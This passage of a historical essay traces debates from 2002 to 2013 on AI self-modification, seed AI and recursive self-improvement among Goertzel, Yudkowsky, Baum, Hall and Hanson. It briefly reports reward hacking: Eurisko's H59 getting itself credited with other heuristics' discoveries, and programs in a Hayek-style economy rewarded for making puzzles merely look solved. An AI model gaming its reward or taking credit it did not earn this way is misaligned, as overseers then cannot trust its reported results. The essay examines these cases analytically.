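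Atkins did see one difficulty in preserving the program's important invariants, the properties that must stay true through every change, during translation. She asked in passing how anyone would mark them. For a seed AI, they would include whatever keeps its acceptance test and its goals intact. An automatic optimizer that broke one could do great harm even if it had no intelligence. She also observed that most software could be made about ten times better without much specialized knowledge. People leave it alone because they don't want to risk breaking it, or to do the work of proving that they haven't.

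The schema system did not exist yet, so nobody could settle the dispute by experiment, and both slowdown figures were estimates from a design. The day after the exchange, Goertzel (2002) wrote in *New Novamente team members sought* that about 20% of Novamente was working and that the team still needed somebody to implement Sasha. The team's eight people split their time between AI research and commercial data mining. Goertzel guessed that they would need three to five years to finish implementing and testing Novamente, or one to two years with another five to ten excellent people. By 2004, according to *Experiential Interactive Learning with Novamente*, the project was still a few person-months of engineering away from its initial experiments in learning through interaction.

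Yudkowsky planned to start similarly. KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) quotes him describing Flare as a language that Flare programs can easily modify, which would let an AI tinker with its own source code. Both men wanted the AI to first modify itself in a language designed to make that easy, and left the harder language (machine code for Yudkowsky, C++ for Goertzel) for later.

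In June 2002, Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about how soon an AI could make intelligent, goal-directed changes to source code. Goertzel said this was harder than mastering human language. Yudkowsky found that "extremely odd". He argued that an AI can experiment with code quickly, and that code doesn't refer to an outside world the AI has never experienced. He added that the AI can find its own solutions, using its own concepts, instead of matching human ones.

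Goertzel replied that programming requires very complex inferences, which is why most people can't do it. His example was a sentence saying that each man owns a dog for which every girl has a special pet name. Sentences with this much logical nesting are rare in English, but he said similar constructions are common in programs.

Neither Goertzel nor Yudkowsky had a system that could do either task, so they were arguing from intuition. Their disagreement still matters for risk. Goertzel expected an AI to understand human knowledge well before it could drastically rewrite itself. He suggested that if Yudkowsky's approach succeeded first, the gap between human-level and vastly superhuman intelligence would be smaller, and Yudkowsky agreed. A smaller gap would presumably leave people less time to find and correct problems. On this argument, the danger depends on how early the AI can edit its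 own source code and how competent it is at everything else by then.

### The definitions of March 2002

The following month, Goertzel's *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (2002) gave rough definitions in words, with less mathematics than Szegedy had asked for. Goertzel thought formalizing them would involve a number of arbitrary decisions, and he wasn't sure how much it would add, since nobody had used the formal versions for calculations or proofs.

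The paper partly meets Szegedy's first two requirements. Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment, so the tasks are goals in environments, and a system scores higher when it can handle more complex ones. He did not prove that the kinds of self-modification differ on this measure.

Part of the paper even supports Szegedy. Goertzel described an imaginary AI in which a metaprogram chooses the program that controls the AI's behaviour. The metaprogram keeps a record of the AI's whole history. It searches through every program up to some enormous length for a simple one that would probably have achieved the AI's goals if the AI had followed it in the past. That program then controls the AI until the metaprogram finds a better one. The idea comes from Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s.

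The metaprogram here is a modification procedure that never changes, yet Goertzel argued that with enough memory and processing power the AI could become arbitrarily intelligent. He concluded that achieving real AI is "basically a matter of memory and processing efficiency". If he is right, a fixed modification procedure does not in principle limit how intelligent the AI can become, and the only reason to change the procedure is to use less memory and processing power.

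The search would take an absurd amount of computation, as Goertzel said. The six-line search program is about 130 characters long, or roughly 1,000 bits, and there are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits. A practical metaprogram has to do much better than trying them all. Goertzel kept the two-part structure anyway and called it critical for an AI more intelligent than its creators.

He then defined two kinds of self-modification. Noetic self-modification (from the Greek for mind) is the degree to which changes in a system's state increase its intelligence. For example, a courier who memorizes a city map gets better at delivering parcels only because the courier knows more. Dynamical self-modification is the degree to which changes in how the system thinks increase its intelligence, as when the courier works out a better way to plan routes.

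Goertzel defined dynamics by behaviour because nobody can look up how a brain thinks. He called a process a pattern in something if the process produces that thing, at least approximately, and is simpler than it. For example, "write 01 five hundred times" is a pattern in a string of a thousand alternating digits. An implicit dynamic is a pattern in the way a system changes over time. Any simple process that models the changes in part of a system well is therefore one of the system's dynamics, whatever the underlying machinery.

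Goertzel's definition avoids the argument about whether a change is to code or to data. Under it, an edit to the search program's step rule and an edit to a table of probabilities are the same change in dynamics if they have the same effect on how x moves. The definition also works for brains, which have no source code to inspect.

But it makes the boundary depend on the observer. The simplest description of the search program is that x is rising as it goes from 12 to 20, and that x stays put once it reaches 20. Somebody who watches a short stretch at a time will say that the dynamics changed, although the instructions and the step size did not. Over a longer period, an observer will find that one rule, climbing the nearest hill, covers both stretches. Goertzel accepted that the two kinds overlap, and wrote that in Novamente dynamical self-modification is to some extent implicit in the noetic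 kind.

He also tried to define substructural self-modification, in which a system modifies its own basic components. His example was a person with a brain implant, or neurochip, that can multiply 1757775555 by 466464444 in a tenth of a second. Goertzel wanted to say that the chip expands what the person can do in some fundamental way. But learning a new skill also lets a person do things that were impossible before, and he admitted that the difference "seems to be mainly one of extent".

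Szegedy's test leads to the same conclusion. Multiplying those two numbers on paper takes 90 single-digit multiplications and roughly as many additions, or about six minutes at two seconds each. The chip is therefore about 3,600 times faster at something the person could already do, which is a big practical difference but only one of efficiency.

Goertzel did have one argument that changes to the components are special. A finite system that never modifies its basic components must have some ceiling on its intelligence, and it can go beyond that ceiling only by modifying them. The appeal to universality has a gap here, because a universal Turing machine has unlimited memory and no physical system does. A machine can't run a program too big for its memory at any speed.

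But the ceiling could be very high. Just 300 bits of memory have about 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system that runs out of room could also add more memory of the same kind. Goertzel's argument therefore shows only that a growing AI eventually needs more hardware, not that it needs to rebuild itself out of something different.

To make substructural change more precise, Goertzel described a system as a stack of machines, M1, M2 and so on. Each state of one machine stands for a whole set of states of the machine below. When the search program is at x = 16, for instance, the chip could be storing that number in many different places, so one state of the program covers a vast number of states of the chip. The changes at each level must also be consistent with what the level below allows. He gave a rough list of five levels for a computer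 program, which apply to the search program and Novamente as follows:

| Level | Goertzel's list | Search program | Novamente |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Computer hardware | The chip | The chip |
| M2 | Operating system | The operating system | Linux |
| M3 | Programming language | The interpreter | C++ |
| M4 | AI program | The instructions | The C++ program |
| M5 | Easily mutable parts | The setting x | The schemas |

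Using the stack, we can define the depth of a change as the lowest level whose rules change, which is neater than any definition Goertzel gave. When Novamente rewrites a schema, the rules at M5 change, but only stored data changes for the C++ program at M4. When Novamente rewrites its C++ source, the rules at M4 change and the C++ language stays the same. This definition answers the objection that all code is data, because one edit can change the rules at one level and only the data at the level below.

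The weak point is that the designers decide what the levels are. Sasha needs an interpreter, which would be part of the AI program at M4 and also the programming language for the schemas at M5, and someone could reasonably count it as a level of its own. The step size s in the search program is just as hard to place, because it is stored data for the instructions at M4 but part of the rule that governs how x moves at M5. Once people agree on a stack, the depth of a change is a matter of fact, but two people who draw the stack differently can give the same edit different depths and both be right.

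Goertzel also claimed that intelligent changes lower in the stack "tend to cause" more noetic and dynamical self-modification, but he gave no measurements. A change at the bottom can affect everything above it, for better or worse. Eurisko's worst damage came from overwriting basic parts of Lisp, about the lowest level it could change. A system that understands what it is changing might do better at that depth, but then Goertzel's claim depends on the system's understanding at least as much as on the level of the change.

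Goertzel later gave up on a sharp boundary even between self-modification and learning, calling that boundary fundamentally fuzzy in *Self-Programming = Learning about* (2011). Koch (2026), in *What does a system modify when it modifies itself?*, writes that cognitive science still lacks a formal framework for distinguishing changes to a low-level rule, to a control rule, and to the norm by which a system evaluates its own revisions.

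## Weak and strong self-improvement: Yudkowsky and Baum, 2002 to 2006

Goertzel sorted changes by what they alter. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked instead whether a change makes the system better at finding further changes. He wrote the paper in 2002, but it came out only in 2007, in a book that Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin.

The paper explains the distinction Yudkowsky had drawn on SL4 between weak and strong self-improvement by dividing any self-improving process into an improver and a content base. In weak self-improvement, the improver is separate from the content and its intelligence stays roughly constant. The content can still grow at an accelerating rate, because new pieces build on old ones. Yudkowsky gives two examples. In the evolution of the hominids, evolution was the improver and genes were the content. Each adaptation for language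 or intelligence made new designs possible and further adaptations more useful, but evolution itself got no smarter. In human culture, the brain is the improver and knowledge is the content. Knowing more makes it easier to learn more, but the brain has hardly changed.

In a strongly self-improving process, better content also makes the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky's example was a seed AI, and he thought no known process was analogous to full recursive self-improvement.

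The six-line search program is weak by this definition, because finding a better dial setting never makes it better at searching. Eurisko is harder to classify because its heuristics were both the content being improved and the means of improving it. The rules it wrote after its mistake with H12 therefore count as strong self-improvement, though the gain was small. Evolution and culture achieved a great deal through weak self-improvement, so whether a process is weak or strong in this sense doesn't determine how much it achieves.

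Yudkowsky expected a seed AI's strong self-improvement to be feeble at first too. Once an AI has improved one of its components, it is partly the cause of that component. Any later gain in the AI's ability, including one from the programmers, may let it improve the component again. He called this self-encapsulation.

Suppose an AI has 100 equally important components and has taken over the design of two of them. The programmers then make the AI 10% better. If the AI can use that gain to make its two components 10% better, the whole system improves by another 0.2%, and the next round adds only 0.004%. If the AI had taken over all 100 components, each round would add another 10%.

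Yudkowsky warned against predicting a seed AI's progress from the history of culture, which in 2002 he thought had grown exponentially. Culture had a powerful improver from the start, but that improver didn't get stronger. A seed AI's improver would start out very weak and keep getting stronger, so the AI's progress could be slower than exponential at first and faster than exponential later. He called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI".

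This caution is sensible, but it leaves the distinction with little predictive power. Knowing that a process is strong isn't enough to predict how fast it will go. The speed depends on what Yudkowsky called the ladder question, whether climbing one rung reveals enough new improvements to reach the next. He said he had no idea at what point self-improvement would become open-ended, or how fast it would go after that. Later writers tried to improve on this with growth equations.

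### Five levels of a mind

The paper's five levels are code, sensory modalities (systems such as vision), concepts, thoughts and deliberation. They describe how a mind is organized, so the title is misleading for anyone looking for levels of self-modification. Tuning a single number in an AI's visual system and rewriting that system from scratch would both be changes to a modality.

A set of scales near the end of the paper, which Yudkowsky called epochs, is closer to the subject. One scale ranks how well an AI understands programs:

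- In the first epoch, it can transform code only in ways that leave the algorithm alone, as an optimizing compiler does.
- In the second, it has some idea of what code is for, so it can see what two different ways of storing the same kind of list have in common.
- In the third, it can invent algorithms and test them against simple measures, such as how quickly a concept comes to mind.
- In the fourth, it can invent a new mental process that contributes to intelligence, and fit it into the rest of the system.

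An AI could edit the same source code in all four. They differ in how well it understands that code, as Yudkowsky's three stages of 2001 do. Separate scales cover how far one improvement opens up others, how much of the work the programmers still do, and how intelligent the AI is overall. Yudkowsky kept the scales separate because an AI could be far along one and not another. For example, an AI that can invent algorithms may still invent worse ones than its programmers do. By 2002 he had a detailed way to rank self-modifying systems, but none of its scales measured depth.

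### Baum's auctioneer

In July 2006 Eric Baum, a physicist turned computer scientist, wrote to Yudkowsky that he had enjoyed the paper but didn't see any real distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. For the details, he pointed to his book *What is Thought?*, in which he had tried to extend the view of the mind as a computer program to understanding, creativity and consciousness. According to Tufts University's course page *COMP 150 ECP*, the book's main thesis is that thought is about meaning, and that meaning comes from capturing and exploiting the compact structure of the world. Hsu (2009), in *Eric Baum*, highlights its argument that evolution compressed a huge amount of information into brains and genes, which AI would somehow have to replicate.

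Yudkowsky replied to Baum's message passage by passage on 14 July and took back some of his 2002 wording. He would no longer call the growth of culture exponential, only accelerating, and he wasn't sure that hominid evolution had accelerated at all. He also thought that calling a process "complex" or "synergetic" explained nothing unless he knew specifically how it worked.

His most important correction was to the claim that a seed AI is a strongly self-improving process. He now said only that it should be possible to build some kinds of minds that strongly improve themselves. This turned part of a definition into a conjecture, since whether a particular AI strongly improves itself now had to be found out. He otherwise stood by the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement.

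Baum's first argument was that the top level of an intelligent system may know very little. His example was the auctioneer in Hayek, a system named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) describe Hayek as an economy of computer programs that bid for the right to act on a problem. The highest bidder pays the program that acted before it, acts, and then collects the next winner's bid, or a reward if the problem is solved.

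Suppose a solved puzzle pays 100. A program that can finish a half-solved puzzle can bid 80 for the chance and make a profit of 20. A program that can half solve an untouched puzzle can bid 60, collect the 80 from the next winner, and also make 20. If a third program bids 85 for the half-solved puzzle and scrambles it again, the next winner pays it only 60, so it loses 25 each time until it goes broke. The auctioneer only has to pick the highest bid, which requires no knowledge of puzzles.

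Blocks World is a simulated world in which a program has to stack blocks in a given order. Starting from random code, Baum and Durdanovic's economy learned to solve almost all random Blocks World problems with stacks 200 blocks high. Competing methods could handle stacks of 8 blocks at most. The economy also learned to unscramble about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube.

Baum thought that minds in general might work like this, and to some extent might have to. The top level could be a chunk of fixed code that tries out the modules below it and keeps what works. Even if there were a way to keep improving that code, he argued, leaving it fixed and adding better lower or middle levels could presumably produce just as much intelligence. He suspected that evolution had worked this way. Bacteria already had something that picked the best option according to simple signals of pain and reward, and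 what evolved afterwards was mostly better information on which to base the choice.

The search program partly supports Baum, because a larger step size lets it reach the high hill under the same acceptance test.

The Blocks World result is ambiguous evidence, though, because a layer can matter a great deal even if it stays fixed. The economy's rules for assigning credit never changed during a run, but Baum and Durdanovic had designed them carefully, and methods built on other principles got no further than 8 blocks. Those methods probably differed in other ways too, so it's hard to know how much the auction contributed.

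A fixed layer can also limit the rest of the system. If auctions take up a tenth of the running time, making the bidding programs infinitely fast speeds up the whole system only tenfold. Baum could reply that better programs would do more on each turn and need fewer auctions. A faulty reward is a worse problem. If the economy pays 100 for any puzzle that looks solved, the richest programs will be those best at making puzzles look solved. Adding smarter programs makes this worse, so somebody has to change the payment rule. Eurisko had a similar problem when H59 rose to the top of its ratings by getting itself credited with other heuristics' discoveries.

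*Economy of Minds*, a recent system, extends Baum's design by replacing the hand-written rules of the Hayek programs with prompts to a language model. All the agents share one model with frozen weights and differ only in their prompts. The auction rules above the agents and the model below them stay fixed, which fits Baum's aside that the middle levels might be the best place for improvements.

### Which level is the top?

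Yudkowsky had several objections to the auctioneer argument. He said that knowing very little isn't the same as being simple, because a giant lookup table is simple and can contain any amount of knowledge. He also rejected Baum's analogy to Hayek's argument that central planners can't run an economy. Baum thought a very smart top level was impossible for a similar reason. Yudkowsky replied that this shows only that the top level can't be as smart as the whole AI, unless it is the whole AI or the other parts do no thinking. He's right that it doesn't follow that the top level has to be simple, but Baum mostly needs the weaker claim that it can be simple, and the Hayek system is an example.

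His main reply was that the argument has little to do with recursive self-improvement. He said an agent can apply its entire intelligence to itself, whichever layer does most of the work and whichever layer improves. He asked why "The AI improves itself" should stop being an interesting idea just because the AI has a simple level on top.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a fixed top level rules out an intelligence explosion. But if it makes no difference which layers the AI improves, then depth isn't what makes self-improvement strong. Later in the same message, though, he claims that deeper layers give more power.

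The confusion arises partly because Baum and Yudkowsky ranked the parts of a system differently. Baum ranked them by control, with the auctioneer at the top because it decides which program acts. When Yudkowsky wrote about reaching "down", he ranked them by what runs on what, with the hardware at the bottom. In Goertzel's stack of machines, the auctioneer belongs to the fixed AI program, and the bidding programs are the easily changed parts that run on it. Baum's top level is therefore one of the deeper layers in Yudkowsky's ranking. Baum's advice to improve only what lies below the top amounts to improving the content and leaving the machinery alone.

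### Does culture improve the improver?

Baum's argument about culture concerns the definition itself. He thought the gap between humans and apes came from language, which let people pass on "thought-programs" that others could then improve. One example was theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. He suggested that people had built on what evolution gave them and passed on their progress in bedtime stories and fiction. Another was the axiomatic method, in which mathematicians derive everything from a few stated assumptions. In Baum's view, people had to discover these ways of thinking, and learning them makes a person more intelligent "in a core way". If he is right, culture improves the intelligence that produces further improvements, and one of Yudkowsky's two examples of weak self-improvement looks like strong self-improvement.

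Whether Baum is right depends on whether it is the hardware or the improver's intelligence that has to stay constant. In a draft passage that he posted in February 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that cultural knowledge "has not altered the hardware of human intelligence". Baum didn't dispute this. But the published definition refers to the improver's intelligence, and a mathematician who knows how to construct a proof is better at producing new mathematics than one who doesn't.

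Neither version gives Yudkowsky quite what he wanted. An AI that rewrites all its software on the same chip is only weakly self-improving if the test is whether the hardware changes, and culture counts as strong self-improvement, at least to some degree, if the test is whether the improver gets more intelligent. It seems better to treat strength as a matter of degree that depends on how much of the improver the process can change and how much better the improver becomes.

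The example of evolution has a similar problem. Yudkowsky acknowledged in his paper that evolution can produce organisms that are easier to improve, because some genes come to control large structures and a small mutation can then have an organized effect. Baum made the related point that evolution finds meaningful chunks and recombines them in new ways. Yudkowsky thought this was no substitute for intelligent design, and he may well be right, but these effects mean that evolution's power as an improver hasn't been strictly constant either.

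In 2006 Yudkowsky accepted that a lot of human mental software could be cultural. Evolution can store only about one bit of information in the genome per generation, and a child who grew up in isolation might not be much more than a chimp. But he thought the true power was in the brain's built-in mechanisms, which he called firmware, and that culture only uses these mechanisms, which nobody designed. For example, people who are told to try to falsify their theories may learn something important about how to think, but carving the same words into a rock does nothing to the rock. Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate with symbols, had picked up some interesting parts of human culture, but Yudkowsky didn't expect him to be capable of a college education.

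These examples show that culture needs a human brain to have its effect. Neither the isolated child, who has the brain but no culture, nor Kanzi, who had some of the culture but not the brain, develops very far. But losing either one ruins an ability that needs both, so the examples don't show which has more room for improvement or would be better to work on. They also don't answer Baum's question of whether culture makes people better at improving things.

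### Do small improvements add up?

Baum also thought that crafting the software for intelligence was NP-hard. No known method is guaranteed to solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, and the time needed in the worst cases tends to grow very rapidly with the size of the problem. Baum thought this difficulty explained why it helped so much to have millions or billions of brains making small improvements one after another.

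Yudkowsky replied that NP-hard problems behave in the opposite way. Improvements to a solution don't add up, because "when you tweak a local subproblem it breaks something else". He argued that if every degree of intelligence were that hard to reach, evolution would have produced no intelligence until it hit on the human brain by luck, and that searching 10^44 possibilities would have been nowhere near enough. A blind search of that size would cover every design of about 146 bits, while his 2002 paper gives the size of human DNA as 750 megabytes, or about 6 billion bits.

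Yudkowsky was right that evolution's improvements had added up, but wrong about NP-hard problems in general. For example, finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities is NP-hard, but you can start with a random route on a flat map and uncross any two legs that cross. Each uncrossing shortens the trip, and the savings accumulate, even though the final route may not be the shortest possible. Since NP-hardness is compatible with steady progress towards a good answer, Baum could believe without contradiction that the problem was NP-hard and that small improvements added up.

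Yudkowsky came close to saying this. He agreed that optimal intelligence is NP-hard, and he credited Justin Corwin with suggesting that evolution may have been working among designs so inefficient that large improvements were still easy to find. He concluded that an AI good enough at searching to run into the really hard problems would first far surpass human intelligence. That follows only if evolution left many large improvements unfound, and nobody had measured how many.

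The computer scientist Kaznatcheev later showed that on some fitness landscapes, which map genes to reproductive success, evolution can't reach even a local peak in a feasible time. But until a population reaches a peak, at least one small change would still improve it. A search can therefore have improvements available even when it can't finish in a feasible time.

A version of the dispute came up again in 2012. Drew McDermott argued that no method of self-improvement can be extended endlessly unless there is a fast method for solving NP-complete problems, a central group of very hard problems. Muehlhauser (2012) answered that McDermott's definition demands too much. It requires each improved program to solve a whole class of these problems efficiently, but an intelligence explosion only requires a program that improves until it vastly outperforms humans.

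*Computation complexity of AGI design* is closer to Baum's view and offers an answer to the point about luck. People could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, so their existence doesn't show that this was likely. In the paper's hypothetical case, human intelligence combines an easy module with a hard one that is practically impossible to design. People could build superhuman AI only by reverse engineering the brain, and could then improve only the easy module.

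If so, complete access to a system's code wouldn't be enough to improve all of it. This is a hypothesis, though. Luck could explain the last step to human intelligence, but not why many other animals, such as apes and crows, got part of the way.

### "The further down you reach, the more power"

Baum ended by asking how weak and strong self-improvement differed. Yudkowsky answered with what he called a cheap shot, though he considered it valid. He challenged Baum to think his neurons into running at 200 MHz instead of 200 Hz or into doing arithmetic without noise, or to think his mind onto a hundred times as much brain.

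One gain he had in mind was a millionfold speedup, from 200 Hz to 200 MHz, at which a year of thinking would take about 32 seconds. His 2002 paper makes a similar comparison for size. The prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for planning, expanded about sixfold relative to other primates over some 5 million years. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years.

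No amount of study will make a person's neurons fire a million times faster, so some gains can't be made by changing only the higher levels. People have achieved a few of these gains indirectly, by building chips that run at billions of steps per second and calculators that do exact arithmetic, but these devices are not closely connected to the brain. In 2002 Yudkowsky imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov linking his brain to a computer, so that its search could feed into his intuitive perception of the board. This would be much better than consulting a chess program on a screen, but the difference is one of degree, as with Goertzel's neurochip.

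Yudkowsky then claimed more generally that "the further down you reach, the more power." He argued that evolution designed the firmware as well as the hardware, so equally huge improvements are probably possible there, but people find it harder to see how the firmware restricts them because they understand it less well. He guessed that the firmware was more important than the hardware. But firmware sits above hardware, so if that guess was right, the deepest layer isn't the most valuable one to change.

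As with Novamente's schemas, a change at a higher level can help more than a faster machine. Alphabetizing a billion names by comparing every name with every other takes about 5 × 10^17 comparisons. Mergesort, which sorts small groups and then merges them into larger ones, takes about 3 × 10^10. Comparing every pair would take 79 years on a machine that makes 200 million comparisons per second, while mergesort would take less than five years on one that makes 200 per second. A person can learn mergesort in an afternoon from a book, which is an ordinary piece of culture.

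Yudkowsky's 2002 paper gives another reason for doubt. Evolution has had less time to work on recent adaptations, so they are probably less optimized than ancient ones, and deliberation is the most recent of all. He expected the human design to contain a huge number of small optimizations and some deficits in its higher-level organization, which suggests plenty of room for improvement near the top. He also says that the lower levels evolved before deliberation and are poorly adapted to it, so there may be opportunities at the bottom too, and neither observation supports a general rule about depth.

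A LessWrong discussion, *Is there a recursive self improvement hierarchy*, separates two things that the slogan combines. One is which layer a system can reach, from source code down through machine code and logic gates to physics. The other is how good the system is at optimizing. The discussion includes a rough guess at how much slower a system runs when it can't reach the lower layers. A system that can write and run assembly language, a readable form of machine code, loses no speed. One limited to a higher-level language might run 10 to 100 times slower, and one that can compute only by marking an external paper tape would run billions of times slower.

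Yudkowsky's slogan is true in the sense that a system able to modify deeper levels of itself keeps all its earlier options and gains new ones. How much it benefits from the new options depends on how well it can tell good changes from bad ones, as Eurisko's trouble with its own control code suggests.

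## Hanson, Hall and Yudkowsky on whether deeper changes speed up growth, 2007 to 2013

If every self-improving program soon gets stuck, it hardly matters how deep its changes go. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, looked back on fifty years of attempts in which programs usually did get stuck. Many researchers had concluded that a learning program can't keep improving itself without limit, and they called the belief that it can the "bootstrap fallacy".

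The hope dates from the beginning of the field. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that sixty programmers would need about fifty years to write an adult mind by hand, so he suggested writing a simple "child machine" and educating it. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project on AI listed self-improvement as one of its seven topics. John McCarthy's Advice Taker, proposed in 1958, influenced later work on logic and planning but never showed the general learning he had wanted from it.

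Hall saw the same divide throughout this history. Programs that learned from experience couldn't learn outside an area fixed in advance, and general programs "learned" only when somebody programmed them. He thought Lenat's AM and Eurisko had come closest to the kind of learning people wanted. The most obvious way for a program to extend itself is to write more code, but research on automatic programming had mostly died out after about 1980. The main part that continued was genetic programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection, and it ran into the same limit as AM and Eurisko.

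There is also a theoretical argument for the ceiling. Every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some patterns over others. Someone who sees 2, 4, 8 and considers only doubling will predict 16 at once, and will be wrong if the next number is 14 because the gaps are growing by two. Someone who gives equal weight to every possible rule can't predict anything. So a fast learner has to favour a narrow range of patterns, which makes it likely to get stuck.

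Hall nevertheless decided that unlimited self-improvement is possible. He called the level of ability at which it begins "universality", a much stronger condition than the Turing universality Szegedy had appealed to in 2002. His best evidence was the scientific community. Individual scientists forget things, die, and get set in their ways, but the community tries out many biases and eventually finds one that fits. Hall saw no upper bound on what science could learn in the long run. He argued that if people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a machine that emulates the whole community.

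Science has progressed for a few centuries without a visible ceiling, but that is only weak evidence that there isn't one. The example still counts against the view that deep changes are essential, because scientists have improved their methods, instruments and institutions while their brains stayed the same. If Hall is right, improvement can continue indefinitely without changes to the most important machinery.

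Hall expected a slow takeoff. He guessed that the average person falls just below the threshold for unlimited feedback, so reaching it would take a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He treated speed as a separate matter. He calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, hardware at the same price would run the same software 1,000 times as fast, and it could produce a person's lifetime output in a couple of weeks. But if a system could only improve up to a certain point, running faster would only get it there sooner.

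One of his reasons for not worrying has held up poorly. He expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but AI has already helped write the code for new AI systems, according to Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

### The level that history left alone

In June 2008 Yudkowsky began arguing about growth with Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote for the same blog. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collect the posts. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly.)

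Yudkowsky's opening post, "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", treats evolution and human thought as optimization processes, which find very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. If you shuffle the parts of a car at random, you will almost certainly not get anything that can carry you, so a process that reliably produces cars must be a powerful optimizer. He called the designs that such a process produces the object level, and the structure of the process itself the meta level.

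On this view, a cat is an object-level product, and the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced it is the meta level. As in his 2002 account of evolution, the products can improve faster and faster while the cycle hardly ever changes. Yudkowsky now compared the cycle to a background interpreter that the programs running on it can't alter. Sex was a rare exception, because it added a step in which genes from two parents recombine. In human culture, the protected part is the brain. Science and writing affect how people think, but he considered their effect on the brain shallow.

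In "Recursive Self-Improvement", a post from 1 December 2008, he divided the process into five levels:

- The object level is a particular problem, such as building a bridge.
- Knowledge is something like knowing how gravity works.
- Metaknowledge is knowledge about how to discover things, such as the scientific method.
- The cognitive level is the brain's own algorithms, which do most of their work out of sight.
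- The metacognitive level is whatever builds those algorithms. For people it was natural selection. For an AI it is the programmers at first, and later perhaps the AI itself.

In human history, each level of this ladder mainly influenced the levels below it. Natural selection produced brains, brains produced science, and science produced bridges, but knowing how to build a bridge didn't improve anyone's visual cortex. An AI that understood its own algorithms could use what it learned to improve them, which would connect the bottom of the ladder to the top.

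On the ladder, the important distinction is whether a system can change the part that does the searching, not how deep in the software that part is stored. Yudkowsky wrote that machine code, and later the laws of physics, could stay fixed under such an AI without holding it back, because no optimizing happens there. This is a better position than his 2006 slogan that reaching further down gives more power.

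Yudkowsky expected a closed loop to have one of two results, which the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* calls "flatline, or FOOM". He saw almost no chance of progress at a human pace, because that would require a very particular law of diminishing returns. An optimizing compiler flatlines. If you run it on its own source code, you get a faster compiler with exactly the same output, so a second round gains nothing. A weak AI would stop for a similar reason, like a chimpanzee told to redesign its own brain. But if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, the process speeds up until something outside it intervenes.

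When a reader suggested that negative feedback might do so, Yudkowsky asked for a plausible example other than diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out. He argued that natural selection had acted on our ancestors with roughly constant power and hadn't needed exponentially more time for each further step in intelligence.

Yudkowsky allowed that some changes to the protected cognitive level would not be explosive. If a series of drugs each added five IQ points, he could believe that the economy would then double about every seven years. For a self-improving AI, he thought even a doubling time of one month was far too slow. Both cases change the protected level, so by his account it also matters how much of that level changes and how well the changes feed into later ones.

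### Hanson checks the record

Hanson answered the same day in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (Hanson, 2008). He took Yudkowsky to be claiming that the level of an innovation largely determines how much it speeds up growth. On this view, a new kind of optimizer, such as natural selection or brains with culture, should matter most, followed by improvements to an existing optimizer, such as sex or science, and then by object-level innovations that open the way to others. Hanson said Yudkowsky had offered no theoretical argument for this ranking, but thought history could test it.

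Hanson started with the fossil record, where one source listed five dramatic events between 3.8 and 0.6 billion years ago, including the first cells and the first animals. Perhaps two of the five improved an existing optimizer, and none was a new kind of optimizer. The arrival of human culture was much less noticeable in the fossils. This part of the test doesn't settle much, because fossils are a poor guide here, as Hanson admitted. One reader also objected that people are very noticeable in the record, since the large animals of North America disappeared at roughly the time humans arrived.

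Human history is a better test. Hanson counted three big accelerations, with the first humans, farming and industry, and he thought the growth rate had jumped by a similar amount each time. On Yudkowsky's ranking, the first should have been by far the largest. Hanson also doubted that writing explained the second acceleration or scientific thinking the third. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He thought farming had more likely come from a slow accumulation of know-how about plants and animals, until people knew enough to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared many times before industry without much effect. He credited industry to networks of specialists, which the economy could support only once it was large and dense enough.

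Hanson agreed that innovations closer to the meta level are probably stronger, other things being equal, but he disputed how much stronger. He also pointed out that the ability to change your own meta level doesn't bring "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes". For example, when Lenat gave Eurisko access to its control code, every edit caused bugs.

In November Hanson added the case of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Hanson thought these conditions were close to ideal for runaway improvement, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs a few big insights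 and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky attributed Engelbart's failure to weak recursion. This is plausible, because a computer can speed up typing and filing, but the inventor still has to do the thinking. If typing and filing take 10% of an inventor's time, making them instantaneous raises output by only 11%. Hanson's explanation could also be true, because it concerns how many separate gains the work required, while Yudkowsky's concerns how much each gain helped with the next.

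### Farmers and wolves

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was overinterpreting him, and that farming hadn't crossed his mind as a major innovation. In his scheme, planting seeds is an object-level trick, but it let a hundred times as many people live in some areas, and eventually produced enough surplus food to support cities, specialists and writing. It had therefore "hit back to the meta level" by putting more brains to work.

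How strongly such a change feeds back into growth depends on what the extra brains achieve. In another post, Yudkowsky guessed that evolution speeds up only with the logarithm of population size, at least while there are still new mutations to try. He assumed that the benefits of mutations follow an exponential distribution, with small benefits common and large ones rare. The best of 100 helpful mutations is then worth about 5.2 times the average one, and the best of 10,000 about 9.8 times, so a hundredfold increase in attempts less than doubles the gain. He didn't claim that every optimizer follows this rule, and inventors can at least share their results. But the example suggests that an innovation's level is a poor guide to its effect.

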